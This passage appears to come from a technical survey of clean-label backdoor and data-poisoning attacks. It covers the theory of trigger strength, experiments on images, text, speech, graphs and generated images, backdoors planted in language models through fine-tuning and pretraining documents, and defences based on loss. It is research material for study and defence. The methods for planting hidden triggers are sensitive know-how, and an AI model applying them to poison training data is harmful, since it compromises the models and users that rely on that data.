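Neither norm fully determines how visible a perturbation is. Turning one pixel from black to white has almost the same ℓ2 norm as changing every value by 8, but the first change makes a bright dot and the second may be hard to notice. A faint pattern is also easier to see on a clear sky than on fur.

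### When a larger trigger separates the data

Wang and colleagues showed that triggers work best in directions where clean data vary little, and also worked out how large a trigger has to be. In their model, the attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger and relabels the example as the target class. After training, the attacker adds the same trigger at the same strength.

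They bound the model's risk, which is its average error in predicting class probabilities. If the error is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, the bounds become

risk on clean inputs ≤ (r + Ch) / (1 − ρ)

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (r + Ch) / ρ.

Here r is the model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data it was trained on, and C is a constant. The overlap, h, is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. If this probability differs between the two classes, h is the larger value. The bounds hold for any trigger perpendicular to the difference between the class averages, and for other triggers if they are long enough.

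Increasing the poison share ρ tightens the guarantee for triggered inputs and loosens it for clean ones. When ρ is 5%, the bound divides by 0.05 for triggered inputs and by 0.95 for clean ones, so the guarantee for triggered inputs is 19 times looser.

The trigger's length and direction affect attack success through h. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction. Then h is 32% for a trigger of length 4, 4.6% for length 8 and 0.3% for length 12. In a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, h falls to 0.3% at a length of only 1.2.

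Wang and colleagues also proved lower bounds on the risk, which depend on how common clean data are where triggered inputs land. If clean frogs are common there, the training data contain similar inputs labelled both "frog" and "bird", and the model has to get some of them wrong. A longer trigger moves the poisoned data away from the clean data, which reduces errors on both clean and triggered inputs.

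For Gaussian data, the perturbation length needed for a successful attack grows with √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n and so raises the required length by about 41%. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful only if the poisoned model's errors, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrink as fast as a clean model's errors would. More data makes this standard stricter, so the increase in required length does not mean that extra data protects a model.

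A tiny trigger can be enough when clean data occupy only a subspace. If two classes of points all lie on a horizontal line, moving the poisoned points up by any distance, however small, puts them on a separate line, where they overlap with no clean data and h is zero. A flexible enough model can then label the two lines differently. Photographs are fairly close to this case because neighbouring pixels are so strongly related that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

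The theorem assumes, however, that the victim learns the poisoned data about as well as it would learn clean data, which becomes less plausible as the trigger shrinks. A model that fits a pair of images α apart needs a slope of 2/α between them, and regularisation discourages steep slopes. The theorem shows that the data contain enough information to recognise a tiny trigger, but a particular network may still fail to learn it.

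### How much stronger the trigger must be when poison is scarce

An attacker who can supply less poison may be able to compensate with a stronger trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Issam Seddik and Mohamed El Amine Seddik calculate this trade-off for a single quadratic neuron, a model simple enough to solve exactly:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The model predicts the source class when f is positive and the target class when it is negative. The first term of f is a linear score, and the second is the squared projection of the input onto a direction u, weighted by β. The two classes are Gaussian, with equal numbers of examples. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds a trigger of strength α to each example and relabels it as the target class, which poisons π/2 of the training set.

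Without feature learning, β is zero and the model is linear. When the poison is rare, the trained model's slope along the trigger is proportional to πα, so a test trigger of strength α moves the score by an amount proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant as π falls, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, u can turn towards the trigger. Training on the poison then makes β roughly proportional to πα². On a triggered input, (u·x)² is roughly proportional to α², so the trigger moves the score in proportion to πα⁴. As π falls, the required strength now grows only as π^(−1/4).

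Cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with it. The table gives the approximate trigger strengths needed for a 90% success rate, measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction. It assumes two classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy.

| Share of source class poisoned | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
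|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

The trigger must be stronger if the clean data vary more in its direction. Doubling the clean data's standard deviation in that direction doubles the required strength, with or without feature learning.

Seddik and Seddik assume that u points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. They checked this in one setting by training u with gradient descent. The trained u reached 95% of the maximum alignment with that direction for a moderate trigger and 64% for a very strong one, and the attack success rate stayed within three percentage points of the best possible. Their analysis suggests that even poor alignment is enough when poison is rare. The quadratic term dominates once the alignment exceeds about π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% when the attacker poisons 1% of the source class and 10% when the attacker poisons 0.01%.

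Because the neuron squares its input, it responds almost as strongly to the negative of the trigger as to the trigger. A network also needs to respond to both to learn the checkerboard from flipped and shifted images.

No trigger strength makes the attack succeed every time in this model. At the 93% clean accuracy in the example, the success rate levels off at about 98.5% when poison is rare, because images vary naturally and the model still assigns some triggered images to the source class.

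Seddik and Seddik tested their exponents on synthetic data and on Gaussian data modelled on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each image collection, they estimated the averages and covariance of two classes, then drew 10,000 training examples from Gaussian distributions with those values. The required strength grew roughly as π^(−1/2) for the linear model and π^(−1/4) for the quadratic neuron. Because the models were not trained or tested on actual images, the results confirm the mathematics but not its assumptions about images.

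In the CIFAR-10 version, with 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 28% without it. But clean accuracy was also higher with feature learning, at 72% compared with 66% on CIFAR-10 and 97% compared with 85% on MNIST. The theory predicts nearly equal clean accuracy, so something else may account for part of the difference in attack success.

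Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on the same four datasets, with features either frozen or free to change. The networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison share tested, for target success rates of both 60% and 90%. They do not give the networks' architecture or measure how quickly the required trigger strength grew. These experiments therefore support the claim that feature learning helps the attacker, but not the exponent of −1/4.

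The researchers connect their result to a finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning language models of very different sizes takes nearly the same number of documents. The match is only partial, because if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the training set grows a hundredfold, the trigger for the quadratic neuron must still be about 3.2 times as strong.

### Why a stronger training trigger can still backfire

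In these theories, a stronger trigger helps the attack, whereas Flynn and colleagues found that strengthening the training trigger eventually weakens it. The results are compatible because Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed, while Wang and colleagues and Seddik and Seddik strengthen it together with the training trigger.

In Flynn and colleagues' theory, a fixed test trigger changes the average score in proportion to the slope along the trigger, Aα / (B + Cα²), which rises and then falls as the training strength grows. If the test trigger has the same strength as the training trigger, the change is

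Aα² / (B + Cα²),

which keeps rising towards A/C. Past the peak, the slope falls, but the test trigger grows fast enough to make up for it.

Seddik and Seddik's linear model behaves the same way. The values in the table come from their exact equations for two classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy. The attacker poisons 10% of the source class, which is 5% of the training set.

| Training strength | Slope along the trigger | Success with a test strength of 5 | Success when test strength equals training strength |
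|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 35% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 59% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 54% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 28% | 98% |

The third column applies to an attacker who can only put a small sticker on a real stop sign, and who should avoid very strong training triggers. The last column is closer to the case of an attacker who can edit the test image freely.

Clean accuracy stays between 91.6% and 93.0% in this example, which assumes unlimited training data. Flynn and colleagues describe a clearer rise, which depends mostly on random errors from limited data.

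A strong training trigger can backfire even when the model learns features. According to the quadratic neuron's equations, β is largest when πα⁴ is about 4, where π is the poisoned fraction of the source class and α is the training trigger's strength in standard deviations. For much stronger triggers, β shrinks in proportion to 1/α². With 1% of the source class poisoned, β peaks at a training strength of about 4.5, while the linear model's slope peaks at 14. An attacker with a fixed test trigger could therefore overshoot at a lower training strength against a model that learns features.

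### What carries over to correct labels

All three theories assume that the attacker relabels the poison, so the model trains on triggered frogs labelled "bird", the same kind of input the attacker will use later. A clean-label attacker supplies only triggered birds. A flexible model could fit those perfectly and still classify a triggered frog as a frog, so Wang and colleagues' bound on triggered inputs does not apply.

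The linear model can still be solved when the labels are correct. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to a share π of the target class and leaves the labels alone. The slope along the trigger has the same dependence on α as before, but relabelled poison makes it larger by a factor of

(1 − π)(1 + 2S²),

where S is half the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations. In the example S is 1.5 and π is 10%, so the factor is about 5. If S were 3, it would be about 17. Correct labels are therefore a greater obstacle when the classes are easier to tell apart.

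The factor comes from how badly each kind of poison fits its label. In a clean model with S = 1.5, a typical target-class image scores −0.69, which is 0.31 from its label of −1. A typical source-class image scores +0.69, so it is 1.69 from −1 when relabelled, a gap about 5.5 times as large. The trigger can shift the score by little more than this gap, however strong it is in training.

The next table shows how much perturbation size affects attack success, again with 5% of the training set poisoned. Even a model with no backdoor would misclassify about 7% of source images as the target class.

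| Training strength | Relabelled, same strength in use | Correct labels, same strength in use | Correct labels, three times as strong in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 8% |
| 5 | 73% | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 94% | 18% | 61% |
| 20 | 98% | 20% | 72% |

A stronger training trigger barely helps when the labels are correct and the trigger has the same strength at test time. The trigger shifts the score by at most about 0.3, but a typical source image needs a shift of more than 0.69 to cross the boundary. Tripling the trigger's strength after training triples the shift. This may partly explain why amplification helped Narcissus, the label-consistent attack and the faint checkerboard so much.

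Perturbing the carriers helps in a different way, by increasing the shortfall the trigger must make up. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* measures a related quantity, a clean model's average confidence in the correct label on target-class images that contain the trigger. It argues that attacks are more likely to succeed when this confidence is lower.

The π^(−1/2) law only partly carries over. When the trigger's effect is small, it is still proportional to πα², so an attacker can still use a stronger trigger to make up for less poison. For the quadratic neuron, the effect is still proportional to πα⁴ but smaller by a factor of about 1 + 2S². With correct labels, however, the shortfall may keep the effect below the level needed for a useful success rate, and then no training strength is enough.

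Real networks are less constrained than these models. On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard succeeded more than 95% of the time with ordinary carriers, correct labels, and the same strength in training and at test time. The linear model would predict that this attack fails. It explains why amplification and hard carriers help, but not why some attacks work without either.

### Measurements with relabelled poison

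Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger size by varying the pixel value of a uniform square in the bottom right corner of the image. The square measured 2 × 2 pixels on MNIST and 3 × 3 on CIFAR-10. They trained residual networks with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Pixel value | MNIST attack success | MNIST clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
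| 1 | 72% | 82% | 51% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 93% |

Attack success and clean accuracy generally rose together, as the theory predicts when the trigger has the same strength in training and in use. The MNIST figures are the better test because the corner of a digit image is normally black, so the pixel value is also the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the square replaced the original pixels, so in a bright corner a value of 1 is a larger change than a value of 30.

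Spreading a trigger over more pixels allows each change to be smaller. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* with a detector that sums pixel values, adding those the trigger raises and subtracting those it lowers. If the trigger changes M values by m each, its contribution to the sum grows with mM, while the random variation from the image's own content grows only with √M. The ratio of the trigger's contribution to this variation is therefore proportional to m√M, the trigger's ℓ2 norm.

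By this rule, a trigger covering all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image could be about 11 times fainter than one covering the 27 values of a 3 × 3 patch. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values, so a trigger covering all of it could be seven times fainter still. The calculation assumes that pixel values are independent, although neighbouring pixels in photographs are closely related.

The researchers tested a random pattern that raises some values by m and lowers others by m. They enlarged each random element into a block and mirrored the pattern from left to right, so that blurring or flipping the image would not destroy it. The attacker controls the training and relabels the poison. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a ResNet-18 gave these results:

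| Change to each value | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| ±2 | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| ±3 | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| ±4 | 95.3% | 87.1% |
| ±5 | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| ±6 | 96.5% | 88.2% |

Making the trigger six times stronger raised the attack success rate by only four percentage points, and the rate did not rise at every step. Some of the variation may be chance, since five random patterns of strength ±4 had success rates between 95.3% and 97.6%. Even at ±1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, the success rate was close to its maximum.

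The visible change grew more steadily. For the example image, structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.992 at ±1 to 0.970 at ±6. With this much relabelled poison, an attacker therefore gains little from a stronger trigger and makes it easier to see.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also made the patch from *BadNets* partly transparent. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% when opaque, 99.6% when half transparent and 95.7% when 90% transparent. The faintest patch had a higher structural similarity score than the dispersed pattern at ±6 and succeeded about as often, so spreading the trigger out had no clear advantage on these small images.

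### Measurements with correct labels

Perturbation size matters more when the labels are correct and the attack's success rate is far from its maximum. Wu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by blending a picture into randomly chosen images of the target class, and they tried smaller versions of the picture. Shrinking the picture reduces the area the trigger covers, but not how much it changes each pixel.

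| Width of the blended picture | Share of the image covered | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 100% | 53.4% | 95.0% |
| 28 pixels | 77% | 48.5% | 94.7% |
| 24 pixels | 56% | 39.5% | 94.9% |
| 20 pixels | 39% | 18.2% | 94.7% |

Reducing the width from 32 to 20 pixels lowers the ℓ2 norm by about 38% if the average change per pixel stays the same, but it cut the success rate by about two thirds. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the victim could not have used it to judge how strong the backdoor was.

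Larger perturbations do not always keep increasing attack success. The gains levelled off when Turner and colleagues raised the trigger's amplitude. When Dao and colleagues raised the perturbation budget, the gains reversed at high poisoning rates.

At a fixed size, attack success can depend mostly on the pattern. With a limit of 10/255, a checkerboard succeeded 95.7% of the time and random black and white pixels succeeded 4.2% of the time, although both have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The dispersed pattern of Wang, Zhao and colleagues is also random and worked at ±1, but the pattern's elements formed larger blocks, and the attacker had 2,500 relabelled images instead of 20 correctly labelled ones.

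Yang and colleagues found a related trade-off when they enlarged the checkerboard's squares. Larger squares survive blurring better but may require moderately more poisoned images, even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

Attack success can rise with ε because larger triggers also affect clean models, even if the backdoor is no stronger. *BackWeak* (2025) examines an attack called SCAR on knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student's attack success rate reached 50% only when the limit on the trigger was at least 24/255. At that size, the trigger already scored 87.95% on the study's measure of how strongly a trigger affects a clean teacher. With a weak trigger instead, the success rate fell to about 2%. Testing each trigger size on a clean model would show how much of the apparent improvement comes from poisoning.

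## Clean-label attacks on text, speech, graphs and generated data

The attacks described so far work on images, whose pixels can change by any amount. A word can't change by 3%, and a chemical bond is either present or absent. Each kind of data therefore needs its own definition of a small change and a hard example.

| Data | A small change | A hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A few extra words, or a paraphrase | A text that a classifier assigns to the wrong class |
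| Speech | A sound much quieter than the voice | A recording that a model mishears |
| Graphs | A few added or removed nodes and links | A graph that a model classifies with low confidence |
| Generated images | A small shift in the generator's internal representation | An image that a clean model no longer recognises once it has the trigger |

In text, speech and graphs, as in images, poisoning hard examples usually works better than poisoning random ones, but the examples nearest a decision boundary are not always the best choice.

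### Text classifiers

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) requires poisoned texts to have accurate labels and resemble the rest of the training data, which rules out most random edits. Typical triggers are an extra sentence, a few rare words, or a paraphrase in a particular style or sentence structure.

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy tested which texts should carry the trigger. They trained a surrogate, the language model BERT, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label of each text in the target class. They then poisoned 2% of the training set, using one of three rules:

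- "Minimum" picks the texts with the lowest probabilities.
- "Above50" picks texts just above 50%, which BERT barely gets right.
- "Below50" picks texts just below 50%, which BERT barely gets wrong.

With two classes, the decision boundary is at a predicted probability of 50%, so Above50 and Below50 select texts near the boundary, while Minimum selects the texts that look most like the other class. Few image studies compare these two kinds of examples.

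Kirci and Gursoy used long film reviews (IMDB), short ones (SST2) and online comments that were either hateful or clean. They tried four triggers on four networks, or 48 combinations in all. Averaging their published results for each dataset gives these attack success rates:

| Dataset | Random | Above50 | Below50 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 38% | 61% | 74% | 77% |
| SST2 | 48% | 66% | 43% | 66% |
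| Hate speech | 41% | 39% | 42% | 60% |
| All | 42% | 55% | 53% | 68% |

Clean accuracy usually changed little. Kirci and Gursoy conclude that confidently misclassified texts work best because the trigger has to override whatever caused the misclassification. This explanation fits the idea of conflicting features.

The averages exaggerate the gain somewhat, because some networks failed to train. In one RoBERTa run with randomly chosen SST2 reviews, clean accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing, and attack success was zero. Without RoBERTa, Minimum's lead over random choice falls from 26 points to 20. Below50 may also have run short of texts. With two classes of equal size, 2% of the training set is 4% of the target class, and BERT may misclassify less than 4% of that class after training on it.

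Whether a text is hard also depends on the network. When the trigger was an extra sentence in IMDB reviews, the texts hardest for BERT produced a success rate of 90.3% against RoBERTa. Texts chosen with an LSTM, an older type of network, produced 5.0%. Choosing texts with BERT hardly helped against an LSTM, where Minimum averaged 61% and random choice 58%.

### Language models and free-form answers

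A language model that answers "positive" or "negative" is acting as a classifier, so the usual definition of a correct label still applies. The clean-label attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used positive examples with positive labels. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added a short phrase to the end of 181 positive SST2 reviews, 5% of that class, left the answers unchanged, and fine-tuned a language model with 80 million parameters. The model classified 99.2% of negative reviews with the phrase added as positive, compared with 9.9% for a model fine-tuned without poison. The backdoor also worked on 73% to 85% of negative reviews from three other collections.

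This attack did not select for hard reviews. The phrase is probably easy to learn because it almost never appears at the end of an ordinary review, much like a pixel that is dark in every clean image. Putting the phrase at random places in both training and use reduced success to 63.8%. The attack also required most of the phrase, since one of its three words alone succeeded only 20.9% of the time. Raghuram and colleagues still found false labels more efficient, as their dirty-label attacks poisoned only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews.

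A correct label is harder to define when the model writes a free-form answer, because many answers may be acceptable. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) distinguishes clean-label poison, which keeps the original answer, from "benign-label" poison, which replaces it with a harmless-looking one. A filter for harmful content could miss both. Some attacks on chatbots instead build close pairs of examples with conflicting answers. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes training data in which the same instructions appear with and without a trigger, followed by different responses. This is a dirty-label attack, and it closely matches the two-point argument.

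*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter definition to models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. The attacker may change the picture but not the caption or answer. Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe people as dogs whenever the trigger is present. A poisoned picture would look like a dog and have an accurate caption, but its features would resemble those of a triggered picture of people. As in Hidden Trigger, the conflict is in feature space.

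Guo and colleagues argue that earlier feature-matching attacks do poorly here because they capture only an image's class, whereas a caption depends on objects, actions and their relationships. They therefore use a diffusion model to generate part of the picture, guided by the triggered picture and its description. The method confines its changes to the region that matters most to a classifier and aims for a natural appearance, but it sets no strict limit on how much the pixels can change. Guo and colleagues report success rates above 80% on four models. However, the trigger is a universal perturbation designed to separate images from their correct captions even in a clean model, so poisoning may not account for all of that success.

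*HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones, though harder to notice.

### A near-constant number of documents

The best-known result on poisoning language models comes from an attack that is not clean-label. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

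In this attack, each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish, and the model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. This was not a clean-label classification attack, because the documents had no class labels and anyone who read one would have seen that something was wrong. The trigger was also useful for predicting the next words, since gibberish followed it. A trigger adds less to a correctly labelled bird photograph, which already contains good evidence for its label.

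The finding therefore does not show that a fixed number of clean-label poisoned images would be enough for a training set of any size. Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests of the label-consistent attack suggest that the number of poisoned images matters as well as their share of the training set. But they did not run the equivalent test, which would keep that number fixed while adding unpoisoned images.

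### Speech

Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, adapted the label-consistent attack to spoken language understanding (SLU). They wanted a model to classify the spoken command "activate" as "deactivate" whenever a short car horn was present. They altered recordings of "deactivate" so that a surrogate model classified them as "activate", added the horn, and kept the correct label. This version pushes a carrier towards the source class, the class the trigger must later override, whereas the label-consistent attack on images pushes it towards any wrong class.

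Decibels here measure how much louder the speech is than the added sound, so a higher number means a fainter addition. At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the added sound, and at 40 dB it has a hundred times. The alteration was limited to 30 dB, and the horn was usually at 20 dB.

The researchers ranked the recordings by the surrogate's loss and compared the hardest with random and easy ones. They describe the hardest recordings as closest to the source class. The percentages in the first column are shares of the eligible recordings. For the clean-label attacks, only recordings of the target class are eligible.

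| Share poisoned | False labels | Hardest | Random | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 79.5% | 21.0% | 35.1% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 93.2% |

The hardest recordings worked best whatever share of the recordings was poisoned. The surrogate's loss is used to measure both difficulty and closeness to the source class, so this result does not separate the two. Results also vary greatly by chance when few recordings are poisoned. With 1.5% of the recordings poisoned, the best result was 99.3%, but ten repetitions with different random seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. At 10%, ten repetitions averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

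Li Xinyuan and colleagues also varied the loudness of the horn, with 10% of the recordings poisoned:

| Horn in training | 20 dB in use | 30 dB in use | 40 dB in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 99.8% | 99.4% | 67.0% |
| 30 dB | 99.5% | 90.5% | 32.4% |
| 40 dB | 5.9% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

Playing the horn louder at test time helped if the model had learned the trigger, but could not make up for a horn that was too faint in training. The same is true of image triggers. At each of these three test-time levels, a louder training horn made the attack stronger. The decline that Flynn and colleagues found in images might appear with louder horns, or might not occur in this system.

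### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. A graph neural network classifies it by message passing, in which each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (2025) studies attacks that add a trigger, a small, randomly connected group of nodes, to correctly labelled graphs. Its explanation, similar to the one for images, is that graphs in the target class contain common structures that already predict the label, and these overshadow the trigger. Enlarging the trigger from 10% to 50% of the size of an average graph made the attack stronger, but also made the graphs look odd.

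The researchers first tried the remedy from the label-consistent attack. They added or removed links to raise a model's loss, then inserted the trigger. This weakened the attack. When they made similar changes to the test graphs too, the attack's success recovered to slightly above that of the trigger alone. The network had apparently learned the altered links as part of the trigger, because a single link can affect many nodes through message passing.

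This result is a reason for caution in interpreting experiments that use an adversarial change both during and after training, as Yu and colleagues did with images. The change may help because it enlarges the trigger, even if making the training examples harder has no effect.

Two other methods worked better. One spreads the trigger's nodes across distant parts of the graph, so that it affects more of the graph and interferes with more of its natural structures. The other poisons graphs that a surrogate model classifies with low confidence or often misclassifies after classifying them correctly earlier in training. On a dataset of molecules, spreading the trigger helped more than choosing which graphs to poison, and doing both worked best. Across four datasets, using the spread-out trigger on low-confidence graphs beat random choice by 20 to 38 points on one type of network and 12 to 28 points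 on another.

The most useful result on conflicting labels is that, when the selection test was repeated with false labels, choosing low-confidence graphs weakened the attack and choosing high-confidence ones worked best. Combining high-confidence graphs with the distant trigger raised success from 66.3% to 86.7% on one network and from 71.5% to 91.2% on the other. Low confidence therefore helps only when the label is correct. As with images, an example that resembles the other class conflicts more with a correct label and less with a false one. But often-forgotten graphs helped with both correct and false labels, which this explanation does not predict.

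Other attacks target models that classify single nodes within one large graph. In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia and colleagues (2025) poison target-class nodes that have few links and that a model is unsure about, using a trigger that already raises the model's confidence in that class. They report 100% success on one type of network, with a loss of at most 0.5% in clean accuracy.

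A poisoned graph can stand out even when its label is correct. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) identifies unusual trigger structures as a separate sign of poisoning and trains triggers to resemble the structures in clean graphs. This may make the triggers harder for a model to learn, since unusual patterns are often the easiest to learn.

### Generated training images

People who have few training images can use a generative model to make more. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* asks what happens when the attacker poisons these generated images. Its authors, Xiang and colleagues, made four new images from each original and poisoned 20% of the target class. They then averaged the success rates over six small datasets:

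| Attack | Natural images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| COMBAT | 22.7% | 7.9% |
| InvLBA (the new attack) | – | 71.7% |

Xiang and colleagues attribute the older triggers' poorer performance on generated images to weaker conflict. On a ten-class set of photographs, a clean model gave the correct class an average probability of 0.33 when natural images contained a trigger, and 0.45 when generated images did. The generator did not erase the triggers, because the attacker added them after it had finished. Too little poison was not the cause either, since adding generated images at the same poisoning rate gave the attacker at least four times as many poisoned images.

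Their other measurement is less convincing. On photographs of pets, the probability barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success fell from 18.1% to 4.4% and Narcissus's from 32.4% to 11.2%. Something else must have contributed to these drops. Perhaps a network learns the trigger against the textures of generated images and recognises it less well on natural ones.

InvLBA adds the trigger during image generation. The diffusion model first compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent representation, then adds noise and removes it in steps. Partway through, the attack changes the latent representation z to (1 + w)z + b, using the same w and b for every image. The remaining steps turn the result into a natural-looking picture. The attacker limits the size of the change in latent space, so the trigger can take a different form in the pixels of each image. When 20 people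 tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five, they were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing.

The success rates ranged from 39.9% on a set with 196 types of car to 98.3% on a small version of CIFAR-10. But the attacker chooses w and b to make a clean surrogate assign images to the target class, so the trigger may also work on a model never trained on the poison. Testing it on a clean model would show how much of the 71.7% comes from the backdoor. The latent trigger left a clean model more confident on the ten-class photographs (0.38) than pixel triggers did on natural images (0.33), yet it was much more successful, so weaker recognition of the carrier can't be the whole explanation.

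### When the training system looks for uncertain examples

In active learning, a model selects which unlabelled examples people should label next. These are usually the examples with the least certain predictions, which tend to be near a decision boundary. An attacker who adds poisoned images to the unlabelled pool doesn't assign their labels, so the images are clean-label as long as people label them correctly.

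Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, studied a trained model that was adapting to new, distorted images. Every image in the pool was hard, because they included only images that the model misclassified. Not all were near a boundary, since a model can be confidently wrong. The attacker took the most uncertain images of the target class, added SIG's stripes, and adjusted noise, blur, brightness and contrast to make the model still less certain. The model could request labels for a tenth of the pool over ten rounds. With 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 pool poisoned, the results were:

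| How the system chose images | Adjustment steps | Poison selected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| Highest uncertainty | 0 | 29.1% | 29.7% |
| Highest uncertainty | 5 | 75.9% | 43.6% |
| Highest uncertainty | 15 | 89.4% | 43.7% |

Here "uncertainty" means entropy, which is greatest when the model gives every class the same probability. When the researchers forced the system to select all the poison in the first round, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time. Uncertainty thus seems to help the attack mainly by getting the poison into the training set. Ten further adjustment steps raised the images' uncertainty but hardly changed attack success.

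Getting poisoned images selected is not enough if the trigger is hard to learn. In one comparison, the label-consistent attack's success rate stayed at about 10% even when the system selected every poisoned image.

The attacker also needs access to the current model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poisoned images on a different model, the system selected them no more often than by chance, even when the two models had the same design but different starting weights. Images near one model's boundary were often not near the other's.

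## Detecting and removing clean-label poison

Defenders can find most dirty-label poison by its wrong labels, but they need other signs to find clean-label poison. The carrier images may be unusually hard to classify, or the trigger may make them unusually easy to classify. Poisoned images may also form a group in feature space or have unusual gradients. Researchers have built defences around each of these signs. Many stop older attacks that use hundreds of poisoned images, but most failed against a recent attack that uses 20.

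The detection rate of a method that flags suspicious training images is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Even a low false-positive rate can mean discarding many more clean images than poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, flagging 1% of the clean images means discarding about 500 of them, 25 times the number of poisoned images in a 20-image attack.

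### Checking labels and losses

People are poor at finding clean-label poison by eye. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the correctly labeled poisoned images, which is close to chance. Abbasi and colleagues recommend label checks for dirty-label poison only. For clean-label poison, they suggest examining the network's internal features or changing how it trains.

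Looking for images with a high loss does not help much in finding poison, because a network that has learned the trigger often has a lower loss on poisoned images than on clean ones. The defence Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore looks for images with unusually low loss early in training. It sets them aside, then trains the network to do worse on them, which should make it unlearn the trigger.

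In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue used ABL's first step against the label-consistent attack. The attacker had poisoned 1,250 CIFAR-10 images, and the defence flagged 2,500, so at least half of the flagged images were clean. The researchers blame these false alarms for a larger loss of accuracy than they saw with most other attacks.

Low loss is also an unreliable sign of poison. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tracked the loss on each CIFAR-10 image under seven attacks. Networks learned some kinds of poison faster than clean images and other kinds more slowly. Poisoned images blended with random noise were harder to learn than clean images when there were few of them, but easier when there were many.

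The BaDLoss defence tracks each image's loss during training, compares it with the losses of 250 images known to be clean, and discards the 40% of the training set that differs most in either direction. In tests of one attack at a time on CIFAR-10, it stopped most attacks but not SIG, a striped pattern that was the only attack to keep correct labels. SIG succeeded 18.9% of the time without a defence and 19.9% with BaDLoss, while clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 84.7%. On German road signs, SIG's success rate was 57.0% without the defence and 60.7% with it.

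### Groups in feature space

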